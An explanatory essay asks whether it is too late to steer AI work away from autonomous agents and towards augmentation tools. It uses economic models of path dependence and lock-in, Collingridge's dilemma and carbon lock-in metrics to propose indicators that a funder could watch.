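# How to tell whether it is too late to change the way people work with AI: indicators of lock-in to autonomous agents

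## What it would mean for the window to be closed

Companies can build artificial intelligence (AI) to do a job for people or to help people do it themselves. An *autonomous agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step task with little human input. For example, a programmer can describe a fault, leave, and come back to a repaired program. An *augmentation tool* extends what a person can do but leaves the work and the decisions to them. An *interaction paradigm* is the prevailing way people and AI systems divide work, such as delegating whole tasks to an agent or working step by step with a tool.

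Anyone who wants to fund more augmentation tools has to ask whether it is too late. The *window* is the period in which a given actor, with a given budget, could still change which paradigm prevails. Judging whether it has closed requires specifying what "too late" means, because the phrase can mean at least three things.

### One job done two ways

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imagined airline choosing between two tools for aircraft maintenance. The trade employed 161,000 technicians in the United States in 2024, at a median wage of $79,000. The first tool, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and heat sensors that guides the wearer through an inspection or repair. The wearer needs no certificate, only basic skill with tools and a willingness to follow directions.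 The second tool assists trained technicians, who still make the diagnosis. A technician uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes from the aircraft bay, and the software prompts for more information, recommends tests and procedures, and fills in the paperwork.

Both tools would get the aircraft flying again. But an airline with the Automator has little reason to keep paying for expertise it no longer needs, whereas the assistant lets technicians take on harder faults than before (and may expose senior technicians to more competition from juniors). The Automator is not quite an autonomous agent, since a person still has to do the physical repair, though its imagined developers hope that robots will eventually do that too. But the system already does the planning and judgement that the person used to do, and this shift is what matters for telling paradigms apart.

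*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that a more capable model need not push the industry towards the Automator, because developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system separately from how capable it is. The paper takes one model, one set of software tools and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and varies only the role of the user. An operator plans the research and uses the system for search terms or summaries. A collaborator divides the plan with the system and can take over its share at any moment. A consultant comments on a plan that the system has drawn up, and may have no direct way of taking over. Approvers and observers are less involved still. An agent paradigm is one in which most products, and the habits of most users, are towards the observer end of that scale. If capability alone fixed the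 position on the scale, a funder could not change it, so the idea of a window depends on the paper's argument being at least roughly right.

### Path dependence, lock-in and the dilemma of control

*Path dependence* is the way earlier choices shape which later choices are easy or likely. The standard example is the width of railway track, called the gauge. The economic historian Puffert's *Path Dependence* recounts that George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on the coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it when he built early railways. More than half of the world's routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. Track and wheels have to match, so a railway that replaces one at a time has to keep the same gauge.

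Builders of new lines also copied the gauge of neighbouring lines so that trains could run through. This is a case of *increasing returns*, in which a technology becomes more attractive to each new adopter as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of the process. Something similar may be happening in software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes agent frameworks, development environments, benchmarks and skills as reinforcing one another, so that wide use of an agent platform gives firms a reason to arrange their work around it. AI companies' business models can have the same effect. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the leading firms have built their expertise and customer base around selling automation, and that start-ups hoping to sell to those firms have reason to follow.

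*Lock-in* is the strong form of path dependence, in which leaving the current path costs more than those who want to leave can pay. Usage varies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the word for the processes that make a choice hard to reverse, while *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, reserves it for cases where a past choice has put the alternatives out of reach. The definition based on cost has a practical advantage over both, because one can try to estimate the cost of leaving and the budget of those who want to leave.

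David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, society can still change a technology's course but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, change is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front (2018) quotes his shorter wording: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives one reason control gets harder: groups with an interest in the technology grow up around it and obstruct attempts to rein it in. A funder who waits for certainty therefore risks getting it only when money can no longer help.

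Collingridge thought that something could still be done. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he believed people could recognise inflexible technologies by features they have from the start: long lead times, large units, high capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He drew these from cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle. He also wrote of a "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy after a decision has proved mistaken. Both ideas are useful here because an observer can use them to ask what changing course would cost before knowing how the technology will turn out or whether anyone will want to change it.

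### Three meanings of "too late"

Someone who says it is too late to move away from agents may mean that agents are common, that they are hard to reverse, or that they have shut out the alternatives. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first is by far the easiest to support. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed flat at 22%.

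The widespread use of agents need not imply much about the other claims. Cursor, a program in which developers write code with AI, is an example. In March 2025 its users were two and a half times as likely to use tab completion, where the software suggests the next piece of code and the programmer accepts or ignores it, as to use agents. By April 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported, twice as many users were running agents as were using tab completion. The company had by then built a new interface around agents, but users could still return to the full editor and the older way of working at any time. Such a fast change might even be a sign that switching is easy, in which case the trend could reverse.

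Counts of agents can also mislead about how much work people hand over. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported figures from Progress Software on business customers of its data platform, Domo, in *企業導入AI Agent真實現況曝光 僅5%放手自動化工作流程* (2026). About 90% of the customers using the platform's AI mainly used agents to explore and query data, and only about 5% let agents run data flows and workflows automatically. These are one vendor's customers, and errors in business data can have serious consequences, so the 5% may not carry over to other kinds of work. Still, most of these "agent" customers look more like operators than observers on Feng and colleagues' scale. Nearly all of them would count as evidence for the agent paradigm in a survey that recorded only whether a company used agents.

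Loss of skill is one thing that could make it hard for people to go back from using agents, even if they wanted to. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people delegate more when AI-assisted work appears to go better than their own, and their skill decays as they delegate. They can settle into a state of low skill and heavy reliance, and a more capable AI can widen the range of starting points that lead there. This is a result about a model, and the decay would have to be measured separately in real workplaces. But if it does occur, an airline whose mechanics had spent ten years following the Automator might have nobody able to use the assistant, even though the assistant was still on sale.

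Agents would have shut out the alternatives if even a willing and able buyer could not get one. Some farmers, for example, would like to control pests partly with predatory insects, but Puffert relates that pesticide drifting over from neighbouring fields often makes this impossible. Such a farmer may have the money and the knowledge to switch but be unable to do it alone. The equivalent in AI would be a world where nobody builds or maintains augmentation tools, or where other firms' systems no longer work with them. That had not happened by early 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a Schneider Electric assistant that helps electricians and engineers find faults, and AI search tools that almost 80% of American patent examiners had tried by June 2024. They consider such tools the exception, but they do not say that the tools have disappeared.

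Wide adoption of an AI system does not by itself show that it is too late to change how people work with it. Researchers on a panel covered in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act* warned that once AI systems are widely adopted, their design choices become much harder to redirect. That may well be true of many systems, but it is worth checking in each case, because the Cursor figures show adoption growing without any obvious loss of the ability to go back.

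### Whose window it is

Under these definitions, a window can be closed for some actors and open for others. British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports one estimate that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The railways could not obtain those savings because collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the benefits came only once a large share of the old stock had gone. After the Second World War the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and the remedy followed quickly. The window had been open to a government willing to change who owned what, even though it had been closed to each railway company for decades.

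The case also bears on an objection from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who doubt that markets often get stuck with something worse. They argue that an inferior outcome lasts only where correcting it would cost more than it is worth. Puffert accepts that this describes the wagons, but adds that the cost was so high only because of the property rights at the time. The cost of switching therefore depends on rules, which some actors can change.

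Governments have this kind of influence over AI too. Acemoglu and colleagues recall that about 10% of American hospitals used electronic health records when Congress passed the HITECH Act in 2009, which paid hospitals to adopt them and penalized those that didn't. Less than a decade later, nearly all hospitals used them. Acemoglu and colleagues also put federal spending on AI research at close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, which they think is enough to make a difference.

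A foundation with a total budget of $5 million has fewer options than a government. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), which models firms caught between low worker skill and automation-centred job design, gives three ways out: a large investment in education, a subsidy for designing work around people, and a legal minimum standard for such design. A government can use any of them. The foundation cannot legislate, and could afford education or subsidies only on a small scale. It might be able to pay for a trial of the technicians' assistant at one airline. That could be enough if airlines were holding back only because nobody had shown that the assistant worked, but it would be far from enough if they had already rebuilt their maintenance operations around the Automator.

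Changing how people work with AI can take access to a platform as well as money. In 2024, developers at a Chinese delivery platform added a simple chatbot to its app that converted speech to text and back, so that couriers with hearing impairments could speak to customers by phone. The gap in customer reviews between these couriers and others closed. An outside funder with far more money would have needed the platform's consent to make the same change.

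A closed window may also reopen. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats the patterns that people settle into with AI as only locally stable, meaning that they can shift when conditions pass some threshold, such as when a run of errors destroys users' trust. Farmers who depended on pesticides have likewise changed their methods when pests became resistant. Any judgment about whether the window is closed should therefore specify a date, as well as who would make the change and with what budget.

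### What a good indicator needs

An *indicator* is a quantity that can be observed repeatedly and whose value should differ between an open and a closed window. Repetition matters because lock-in happens over time. The McKinsey survey covers agents every year, so it can show a trend, or the lack of one among smaller firms. The Domo figures come from a single disclosure and can't show whether the 5% is rising.

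An indicator's value should also differ depending on whether the window is open or closed. This requirement is harder to meet, and it rules out some of the most quoted numbers. Suppose nine in ten programmers would use agents if the window were closed, and just as many would if it were open, because agents are good at the job. Finding that nine in ten use agents would then not help a funder tell whether the window is closed. The share of Cursor users who run agents has this weakness. The share who go back to the editor after trying agents, or the time it takes them to work well without agents again, would be better evidence of whether people can still go back to working without them.

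Someone should also state in advance what level of agent use would mean the window has closed. If a pessimist picks 40% of large organisations and an optimist picks 60%, both after seeing the data, no result could prove either of them wrong. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but writing it down first, with the reason for it, makes it possible to be wrong. It also guards against treating every rise in agent use as proof of lock-in.

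Five candidates look promising enough to test against these requirements:

- Infrastructure spending is the money that companies commit to chips, data centres and power, which could tie them to agents if the equipment lasts long and serves little else.
- Reinforcement-learning (RL) environments are simulated workplaces or programs in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, so that training can reinforce what succeeded, and heavy investment in them could make models steadily better at working alone than at working with people.
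- Workflow integration is the extent to which organisations have rearranged jobs and procedures around agents, and so would have to rearrange them again in order to leave.
- Developer tooling is the stock of frameworks, protocols and benchmarks that programmers build on, which could make an agent the cheap thing to build and an augmentation tool the expensive one.
- Legal definitions are the terms in which laws and technical standards describe AI agents and assign responsibility for them, and they could write one division of work into rules that are slow to amend.

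## Economic models of lock-in and the signs they predict

None of these five candidates means much without an account of how lock-in happens. Economists have worked on such accounts since the 1980s, but they disagree about how often lock-in does harm, and their models predict different signs of it.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

W. Brian Arthur's model of increasing returns is the usual starting point. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that an economy can become locked in to a technology that may not be the most efficient, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that standard taxes or subsidies will not easily shift. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives the assumptions in full.

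Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose immediately and keep that choice. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The payoff from each technology rises with the number of people who have already chosen it, because technologies improve with use. Arthur notes that supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once they were flying. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract customers. The order in which people arrive looks like a series of coin tosses to an observer who knows everything else.

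Let A be autonomous agents and B augmentation tools, with invented payoffs:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters who prefer A | 14 + 0.02 per earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.02 per earlier adopter of B |
| Adopters who prefer B | 10 + 0.02 per earlier adopter of A | 14 + 0.02 per earlier adopter of B |

At first everyone follows their own preference. A's lead, meaning the number of people who have chosen A minus the number who have chosen B, moves up or down by one with each arrival. If the lead reaches 150 by chance, it makes A 3 units more attractive to someone who prefers B. They still choose B, because their own preference for B is worth 4 units. Once the lead passes 200, it outweighs that preference, and both kinds of adopter choose A. Every later arrival then adds to the lead, so B can no longer recover by chance.

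The barrier is the strength of the preference divided by the gain from each earlier adopter, here 4 divided by 0.02, or 200. There is an identical barrier where B leads by 200. Arthur shows that the lead is certain to cross one of them eventually, but nobody can predict which.

Standard results about random walks of this kind give each technology an even chance of winning when neither leads. If A gets 100 ahead, its chance rises to 75%, because the lead is now three times as far from B's barrier as from A's. Starting with no lead, the contest lasts about 40,000 arrivals on average. If each earlier adopter added 0.2 instead of 0.02, the barriers would be at 20 and the contest would last only about 400. The window therefore closes much faster where people care less about the difference between the technologies, or gain more from doing what others do.

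Market share can reveal little about lock-in. If A crosses its barrier after 40,000 arrivals, it has about 50.25% of the adopters, so the market looks almost even although it is already locked in to A. Conversely, if payoffs did not depend on earlier adopters and 80% of people preferred A, A would have a share of about 80% without any lock-in.

### The price of reversing a lead

Someone who wanted to keep B in use could pay people to choose it. While A's lead is below 200, people who prefer B choose it without payment. At a lead of 1,000, A has an advantage of 20 units from its earlier adopters, against these people's preference of 4 for B, so each of them would need a subsidy of more than 16 to choose B. Paying only this group would hold the lead roughly steady rather than reduce it, because people who prefer A would keep arriving in equal numbers. Persuading those people to choose B would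 take more than 24 each.

To hand the market to B, the payer could win every arrival until B was 200 ahead. The cost depends heavily on when the campaign starts:

| A's lead at the start | Subsidy for the next adopter who prefers B | Subsidy for the next adopter who prefers A | Total cost of handing the market to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 | about 200 |
| 200 | none | 8 | about 800 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 24 | about 10,400 |
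| 2,000 | 36 | 44 | about 40,400 |

The totals assume that the payer can see each adopter's preference and pays no more than necessary. Doubling the lead from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the total cost, because the payer has to win over more people and pay each of them more.

A small subsidy can change which technology wins, but only before lock-in. Suppose a government paid 1 unit to everyone who chose B. If the payments began when the technologies were level, they would move both barriers in B's favour and raise its chance of winning from 50% to 62.5%. If they began at a lead of 1,000, they would not change a single decision. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process at the outset. He also warns that the eventual payoff from a technology may be hard to establish, and that exploring many unknown ones is expensive. A government that acts while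 a small subsidy is still enough may therefore back the wrong technology, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

### When increasing returns do not lead to lock-in

Arthur's result depends on a technology continuing to gain value as more people adopt it. If earlier adopters could never add more than 3 units to the value of A, people who prefer B by 4 would still choose B, however far ahead A got. Two technologies can also share a market when their users' circumstances differ enough. Ring frames and mules, two machines for spinning cotton, did so until the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient but needed cotton from a narrow range of grades, and manufacturers had access to different qualities of raw cotton. Some returns diminish with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Something similar might happen with agents if heavy use drove up the price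 of computing power.

AI also differs from the economic model because agents and augmentation tools can share parts. The same AI model can power both, and the same editor can support both, as Cursor does. Suppose that each person who chooses one kind of tool adds 0.02 to its value and 0.015 to the value of the other. Only the difference, 0.005, now favours whichever is ahead. The barrier moves from 200 to 800, and the subsidy needed at a lead of 1,000 falls from 16 to 1. The share of what the industry builds for agents that would also serve augmentation tools may therefore matter more than the total amount it builds.

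Adopters in Arthur's model also choose only once. Many software users can choose again next month, which should make a technology's lead easier to reverse, unless they have rearranged their work or lost skills.

### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, base their doubts about harmful lock-in on a distinction between three degrees of path dependence:

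- First-degree path dependence does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life, and be none the worse for it.
- Second-degree path dependence leads to regret, but nobody could have known better at the time.
- Third-degree path dependence leads to an outcome that people could have improved on, at a gain greater than all the costs of doing so, and yet did not.

They regard only the third degree as a market failure, and they knew of no convincing example.

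Liebowitz and Margolis start from another of Arthur's examples, in which all adopters are alike. The first adopters get 10 from A or 4 from B. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, and B's by 3, so B would have the higher payoff once more than 30 people had chosen it. But the first adopter picks A, which makes A still better for the second, and nobody ever adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this mistake was unavoidable if nobody knew the payoffs, and that anyone who did know them could acquire B and pay people to try it.

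Such an entrepreneur could make a profit. Paying slightly more than 6 to each of the first ten adopters and 3 to each of the next ten would cost about 90 and bring B level with an untried A. Over 100 adopters, B would yield 1,750 in total and A only 1,450, so the entrepreneur could recover the 90 from the extra 300.

The history of home video seems to support them. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. But a Betamax tape was too short to record a whole football game, and the rival VHS format used a larger cassette that could record for longer. RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Despite Betamax's early lead, its share of world sales was down to 12% by 1983.

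The best-known supposed example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, has also held up poorly. The economic historian Paul David argued that it shut out a much better layout, Dvorak. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for Dvorak's dramatic superiority came from dubious experiments. They cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman put it at about 10%. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that retraining typists would cost more than it gained.

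### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the objection sets too strict a test. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, points out that third-degree path dependence requires people to refuse a gain that would more than cover every cost of obtaining it, including the cost of negotiating the change. Rational people would be unlikely to stay in that position for long, so the scarcity of examples is unsurprising. David and Arthur instead use "lock-in" for a stable state, good or bad, that a system leaves only when something outside disturbs it. If the state is bad, the cost of escape is part of the loss, because a different choice at the start might have avoided that cost.

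David adds that people rarely let a mistake grow without responding. They write patches, set up task forces and retrain staff, and the money they spend counts as productive investment. A society may therefore pay for years to live with an early decision without ever seeing a spectacular failure.

The other main reply is Puffert's argument that the cases that interest proponents of path dependence usually involve people who could not foresee the consequences of their choices. Liebowitz and Margolis would class these cases as second-degree path dependence and see no market failure in them. If companies adopt agents and discover ten years later that their staff have lost skills nobody expected to need, that too would be second-degree. But a funder might still have done some good by paying for research on skill loss while companies were deciding. David similarly concludes that where increasing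 returns are strong, governments should try to keep options open for longer and improve the information available, which does not require them to choose a winning technology.

The argument about entrepreneurs is strong where somebody can own the better alternative. Sony's rivals, for example, stood to profit from VHS. But nobody owns the practice of working step by step with AI, so a company that spent heavily on teaching it would share the benefits with every competitor selling similar tools. The company could still profit from its own product, so the argument still has some force, but it is a better guide to whether a good augmentation product will find a backer than to whether augmentation as a whole will.

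### Delegation without checking

Arthur's model is about which technology people adopt, while Hila's delegation-verification model is about what they do once they have an AI system, especially whether they check its work. It describes five strategies, ranging from "reflective augmentation", in which the user challenges the AI's output and accepts a conclusion only after working through the reasons, to "instrumental delegation", in which the user accepts the output by default. In between, users may audit results before using them, develop work jointly with the AI, or hand over only what matters least.

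After each interaction, three signals can move a user from one strategy to another: how competent the AI seems, how noticeable its errors are, and how much effort checking takes. How users respond also depends on their history and disposition. Some come to trust the AI and delegate more, then notice errors and pull back. Others begin wary and settle into checking whatever matters most. A third group starts with high trust and cares mainly about volume. Because these users check little, they find errors late, so little disturbs their trust. Hila calls this "throughput lock-in".

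Choices that suit each user may not suit the group. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not contributing, although everyone would gain if all contributed. Suppose ten colleagues share a body of work. Checking one's own part takes 3 units of effort and brings 1 unit of benefit to each of the ten, including the checker. Anyone who checks ends up 2 units worse off, so nobody does, although each would be 7 units better off if everybody did. In Hila's account, shared standards of evidence decline in this way unless communication or institutional rules maintain them.

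This kind of lock-in may be cheaper to undo than Arthur's. In the example with ten colleagues, a payment of just over 2 is enough to make someone check, however many of the others have stopped, whereas in Arthur's model the payment needed keeps rising as the leading technology gets further ahead. An employer could also require people to check.

The model describes well how careful people might drift into careless habits, but it is weak evidence that they do. It treats the AI as either reliable or error-prone and leaves out what users expect of AI before they start. Hila chose the three paths because they seemed plausible, and the rule for moving between strategies lists the influences but does not specify how many errors, or how much trust, would make a user switch. Supporting a claim that the quality of work falls once delegation passes some level of adoption would require measuring that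 level.

### The dispute over AI

Acemoglu and colleagues list path dependence among the market failures that lead companies to invest too little in what they call pro-worker AI, alongside misaligned incentives and an ideology that favours automation. Their version of path dependence concerns the companies that build AI more than the people who use it. In Arthur's terms, the leading firms' history of selling automation has raised the payoff from A for the companies that decide what to build.

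The paper supports its case with hypothetical and real examples, such as the assistant for electricians. These show that companies can build augmentation tools, but not how much investment goes to each kind of AI, let alone how much would have gone to augmentation tools if the leading firms had started out differently. Company filings can help estimate actual investment, but not what it would have been.

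Acemoglu and colleagues also give a reason to think augmentation has a natural advantage in much skilled work. A system that replaces an expert has to be nearly flawless, but one that helps an expert can be useful despite many faults, as a stethoscope is. This advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable, so a shift towards agents might reflect better agents rather than path dependence.

The economist Joshua Gans objects to the whole category of pro-worker AI, which Acemoglu and colleagues define as AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans points out that expertise is expensive partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability may lower the pay of those who already had it. Universal schooling does the same, and people don't call it anti-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that schools using an AI aid for teachers might want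 to hire more teachers. Gans replies that the aid might instead let more people teach well, which Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say has mixed effects on workers. He thinks economists should identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels, before they recommend promoting one type of technology over another.

Gans argues persuasively that a tool's effect on wages depends on how many people can use it, what they did before and how demand responds, and that a designer can know little of this in advance. But it is easier to tell who will do the work and make the decisions. The designs of the two aircraft-maintenance tools, for example, show which one leaves the diagnosis to the technician. A funder can therefore tell an agent from an augmentation tool without knowing which will raise wages.

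Gans's demand for a missing price is harder to meet, though Arthur's model suggests a candidate. In that model, each early adopter of B makes B better for later adopters and isn't paid for it. The first companies to learn how to work well with an augmentation tool could help later users in the same way. That would be the kind of market failure Gans asks for, but its size is unknown, and early users of agents also help later users of agents. Justifying a subsidy for augmentation tools in particular would require evidence that they have more unexplored potential than agents. Acemoglu and colleagues believe they do, but their examples are not enough to establish it.

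### What an observer should look for

Each account implies different signs of a closing window:

| Account | Sign that the window is closing | Sign that it is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | People who would rather have an augmentation tool choose agents, and it takes a growing discount to win them back | The discount stays the same, or the gains from wider use level off |
| Liebowitz and Margolis | Buyers and investors know of a better tool that would repay the cost of switching, and still nobody moves | New augmentation products quickly take customers from established agents |
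| David | Organisations spend more each year on coping with the faults of agents they cannot replace | Organisations can put off lasting commitments until they know more |
| Hila | Users check less over time and do not resume after a serious error | Users check more after an error and keep doing so |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Builders keep funding automation where an augmentation tool promises as much profit | Builders move money to augmentation tools when the expected profit changes |

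Some of these signs are easy to misread. If no company offers an augmentation tool for some task, Liebowitz and Margolis would suspect that nobody wants one enough to pay for it, while Acemoglu and colleagues would suspect that companies never looked into building one. A trial could help show which is right. If technicians who try such a tool will pay what it costs to supply, and companies still won't build it, the first explanation becomes hard to defend.

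Hila's sign is best observed after an agent has made a serious and visible error. A steady decline in checking may be sensible if the AI is making fewer mistakes. But if users check no more a month after the error than they did before it, improved reliability is a poor explanation for the decline.

Arthur's sign is the most informative and the hardest to isolate, because agents are improving for reasons unrelated to how many people use them. A growing discount could mean only that the latest agents are better. One way to separate the two effects is to compare groups that have the same agent at the same time but differ in how many of their colleagues, suppliers or customers already use it. If people in the heavy-use groups need a larger discount to choose an augmentation tool, and the groups had similar preferences to begin with, then adoption itself is making agents harder to leave. If the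 discount is the same in every group, agents may be popular without being hard to leave.

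## How lock-in is measured in energy systems

Energy researchers have quantified a similar problem by estimating how much it would take to make the owner of a coal-fired power plant give it up. They use the term "carbon lock-in" for the tendency of such technologies to persist and to keep out cleaner ones. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in the early 2010s that continuing to invest in conventional energy until 2020 would raise the investment needed by 2035 fourfold.

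### Scoring an asset

Erickson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing carbon lock-in*, set out to measure the speed, strength and scale of carbon lock-in. They compared two IEA scenarios, one in which the world carried on as it was and one designed to limit warming to 2°C, and gave each type of equipment four scores:

- Equipment lifetime is the number of years that the equipment normally runs. The longer it lasts, the less often its owner has occasion to choose again.
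- Over-committed emissions are the lifetime carbon dioxide from equipment installed between 2015 and 2030, minus what the 2°C scenario would allow. A country that builds two identical coal plants a year, when the low-carbon path has room for one, over-commits one plant's lifetime emissions each year.
- The financial barrier to unlocking is the carbon price at which replacing the equipment early would cost no more than continuing to run it.
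- Techno-institutional effects are the advantages that an established technology gets from subsidies, political influence, trained staff and consumer habit. The proxy for them is market share in 2030. Coal power reaches 44% in the high-carbon scenario and 23% in the low-carbon one, so its score is 44 divided by 23, or 1.9.

The financial barrier shows most clearly how a past choice makes a later one more expensive. Suppose that a coal plant costs $25 per megawatt-hour to build and $30 to run, that wind power costs $60 in all, and that coal emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Before the plant is built, coal costs $55 and wind costs $60, so a carbon price of $5 per tonne is enough to make wind competitive. Once the plant is built, the $25 can't be recovered, and the owner compares the $60 for wind with only the $30 it costs to run the plant. The carbon price then has to reach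 $30, six times as much as before, even though neither technology has changed.

These figures are invented. In their actual calculation, Erickson and colleagues used the replacement's expected cost halfway through the old equipment's life. For a coal plant that lasts 40 years, they assumed 20 years of further progress in wind power. The barrier would therefore be higher if people stopped investing in wind and its cost stopped falling.

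### Which assets came out worst

The analysis covered a wide range of equipment. SEI's *Global Assessment of Carbon Lock-In Risks by Fuel and Sector*, a chart of the results from the Stockholm Environment Institute, includes water heaters, cement kilns, ships and aeroplanes, on a scale of carbon prices that runs from $1 to $10,000. Three types of asset accounted for most of the 270 billion tonnes of over-committed emissions:

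| Asset | Lifetime | Over-committed emissions (billion tonnes) | Carbon price needed to retire it early (per tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power plants | 45 years on average | 200 | about $30 |
| Gas power plants | possibly decades | 25 | $20 |
| Cars with combustion engines | relatively short | 14 | over $1,000 |

Coal plants ranked worst overall because there would be so many of them and they last so long. Unlocking them would take a carbon price of $30, which was lower than for most other assets but still more than most countries charged at the time. Cars wear out fairly soon, but paying people to scrap them early would be extremely expensive. Getting drivers to buy efficient cars in the first place would be far cheaper. An observer would have missed the problem with cars by looking only at lifetime, and underrated coal by looking only at the carbon price.

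The results depend heavily on the two scenarios, and Erickson and colleagues regard gas as especially uncertain because its price fluctuates and its role in a low-carbon future is disputed. The score for techno-institutional effects looks weakest because it is based on market shares in the scenarios. It measures the difference between two modelled futures and includes no direct evidence about subsidies or habits. In Arthur's model, too, market share was a poor guide to lock-in. Erickson and colleagues mention more direct measures that a local study could use, such as research spending, political donations, jobs and the strength of consumer habits.

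The method also counts only new equipment. A country with hundreds of old coal plants and no plans for more would have no over-committed emissions from coal, even if the old plants were hard to close. Similarly, anyone who measures only new spending on AI agents would miss how hard it is to stop using the agents already in place.

### Depth and the cost of being wrong

Some lock-in may be acceptable. Researchers have argued about this over carbon capture and storage, which traps and stores carbon dioxide from a power plant or factory. Vergragt, Markusson and Karlsson (2011), in *CCS, BECCS and the escape from carbon lock-in*, describe critics' fear that heavy investment in the technology would prolong fossil fuel use until at least the end of this century.

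Shackley and Thompson (2012), in *Lost in the mix*, argue that the problem is the depth of lock-in, not lock-in as such. Deeper lock-in leaves less flexibility and raises the "error cost", meaning the cost of a decision that turns out to rest on a mistaken understanding. They drew up technical and institutional indicators of flexibility and applied them to a generator that burns landfill gas, a conventional nuclear power plant, and a carbon-capture plant then under development in California. These cases make sense to compare because an owner can replace a small landfill generator without much disruption, whereas a nuclear plant takes years and a great deal of money to build, and a carbon-capture plant also needs somewhere to put the carbon dioxide. They recommend using such indicators to judge individual projects.

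An example from Economic Consulting Associates' *Carbon lock-in toolkit* (2015), a guide written for the British government's development ministry, shows why error cost matters. A country has to choose between a low-carbon and a high-carbon path without knowing how heavily international climate policy will penalise emissions. The figures are illustrative:

| Future cost of emissions (per tonne) | Cost of the low-carbon path | Cost of the high-carbon path |
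|---|---|---|
| $0 | $900 million | $700 million |
| $25 | $1,000 million | $900 million |
| $50 | $1,100 million | $2,000 million |

The high-carbon path is cheaper in two of the three futures. But choosing it wrongly costs $900 million, while choosing the low-carbon path wrongly costs at most $200 million. If all three futures are equally likely, the low-carbon path is cheaper on average, at $1,000 million against $1,200 million. If the chances are 40%, 50% and 10%, the high-carbon path is slightly cheaper, at $930 million against $970 million. By the same reasoning, a funder who believes agents will probably turn out better could still sensibly pay to keep augmentation tools available, if the loss from being wrong about agents would be large enough.

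Flexibility also costs money. Economic Consulting Associates looked at whether South Africa should design new coal plants so that carbon capture could be added later. This design would pay off only if the chance of needing capture was above 68%, and the guide warns that the evidence behind this figure is weak.

### A lock-in rule in practical use

Gold Standard, an organisation that certifies projects for the sale of carbon credits, has turned the idea into a pass-or-fail procedure. Gold Standard's *Analysis of Lock-in Risk* (2026) sets out four steps for large projects:

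1. The developer establishes how long the technology will operate, normally from a table of default lifetimes. A basic cookstove gets 4 years, a diesel or gas generator 20, an industrial boiler 25 and a large solar plant 30.
2. The project must fit the host country's climate plans and must not outlast any legal date for phasing out the technology.
3. A project that lasts more than ten years must meet a benchmark for emissions, such as less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour for grid electricity. Otherwise it must do at least as well as the best alternative that is feasible locally. The developer cannot dismiss an alternative merely because it is expensive.
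4. The project must not take too much of a scarce resource. It passes automatically if it acquires less than 500 hectares of arable land, for example, or uses less than 1% of the renewable fresh water in its catchment.

Small projects and those using technologies that Gold Standard lists as safe need only the first two steps. Large solar plants are on that list despite their 30-year lifetime, since a long life is a problem only if the asset keeps a country on a path it may want to leave.

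A project that exceeds the resource limits can still pass. If a more efficient alternative exists, the developer has to use independent cost estimates to work out whether that alternative would be financially viable. The project passes only if the alternative would not be viable even with money from carbon credits. Similarly, a funder of augmentation tools has to work out whether the available budget would be enough to make the alternative happen.

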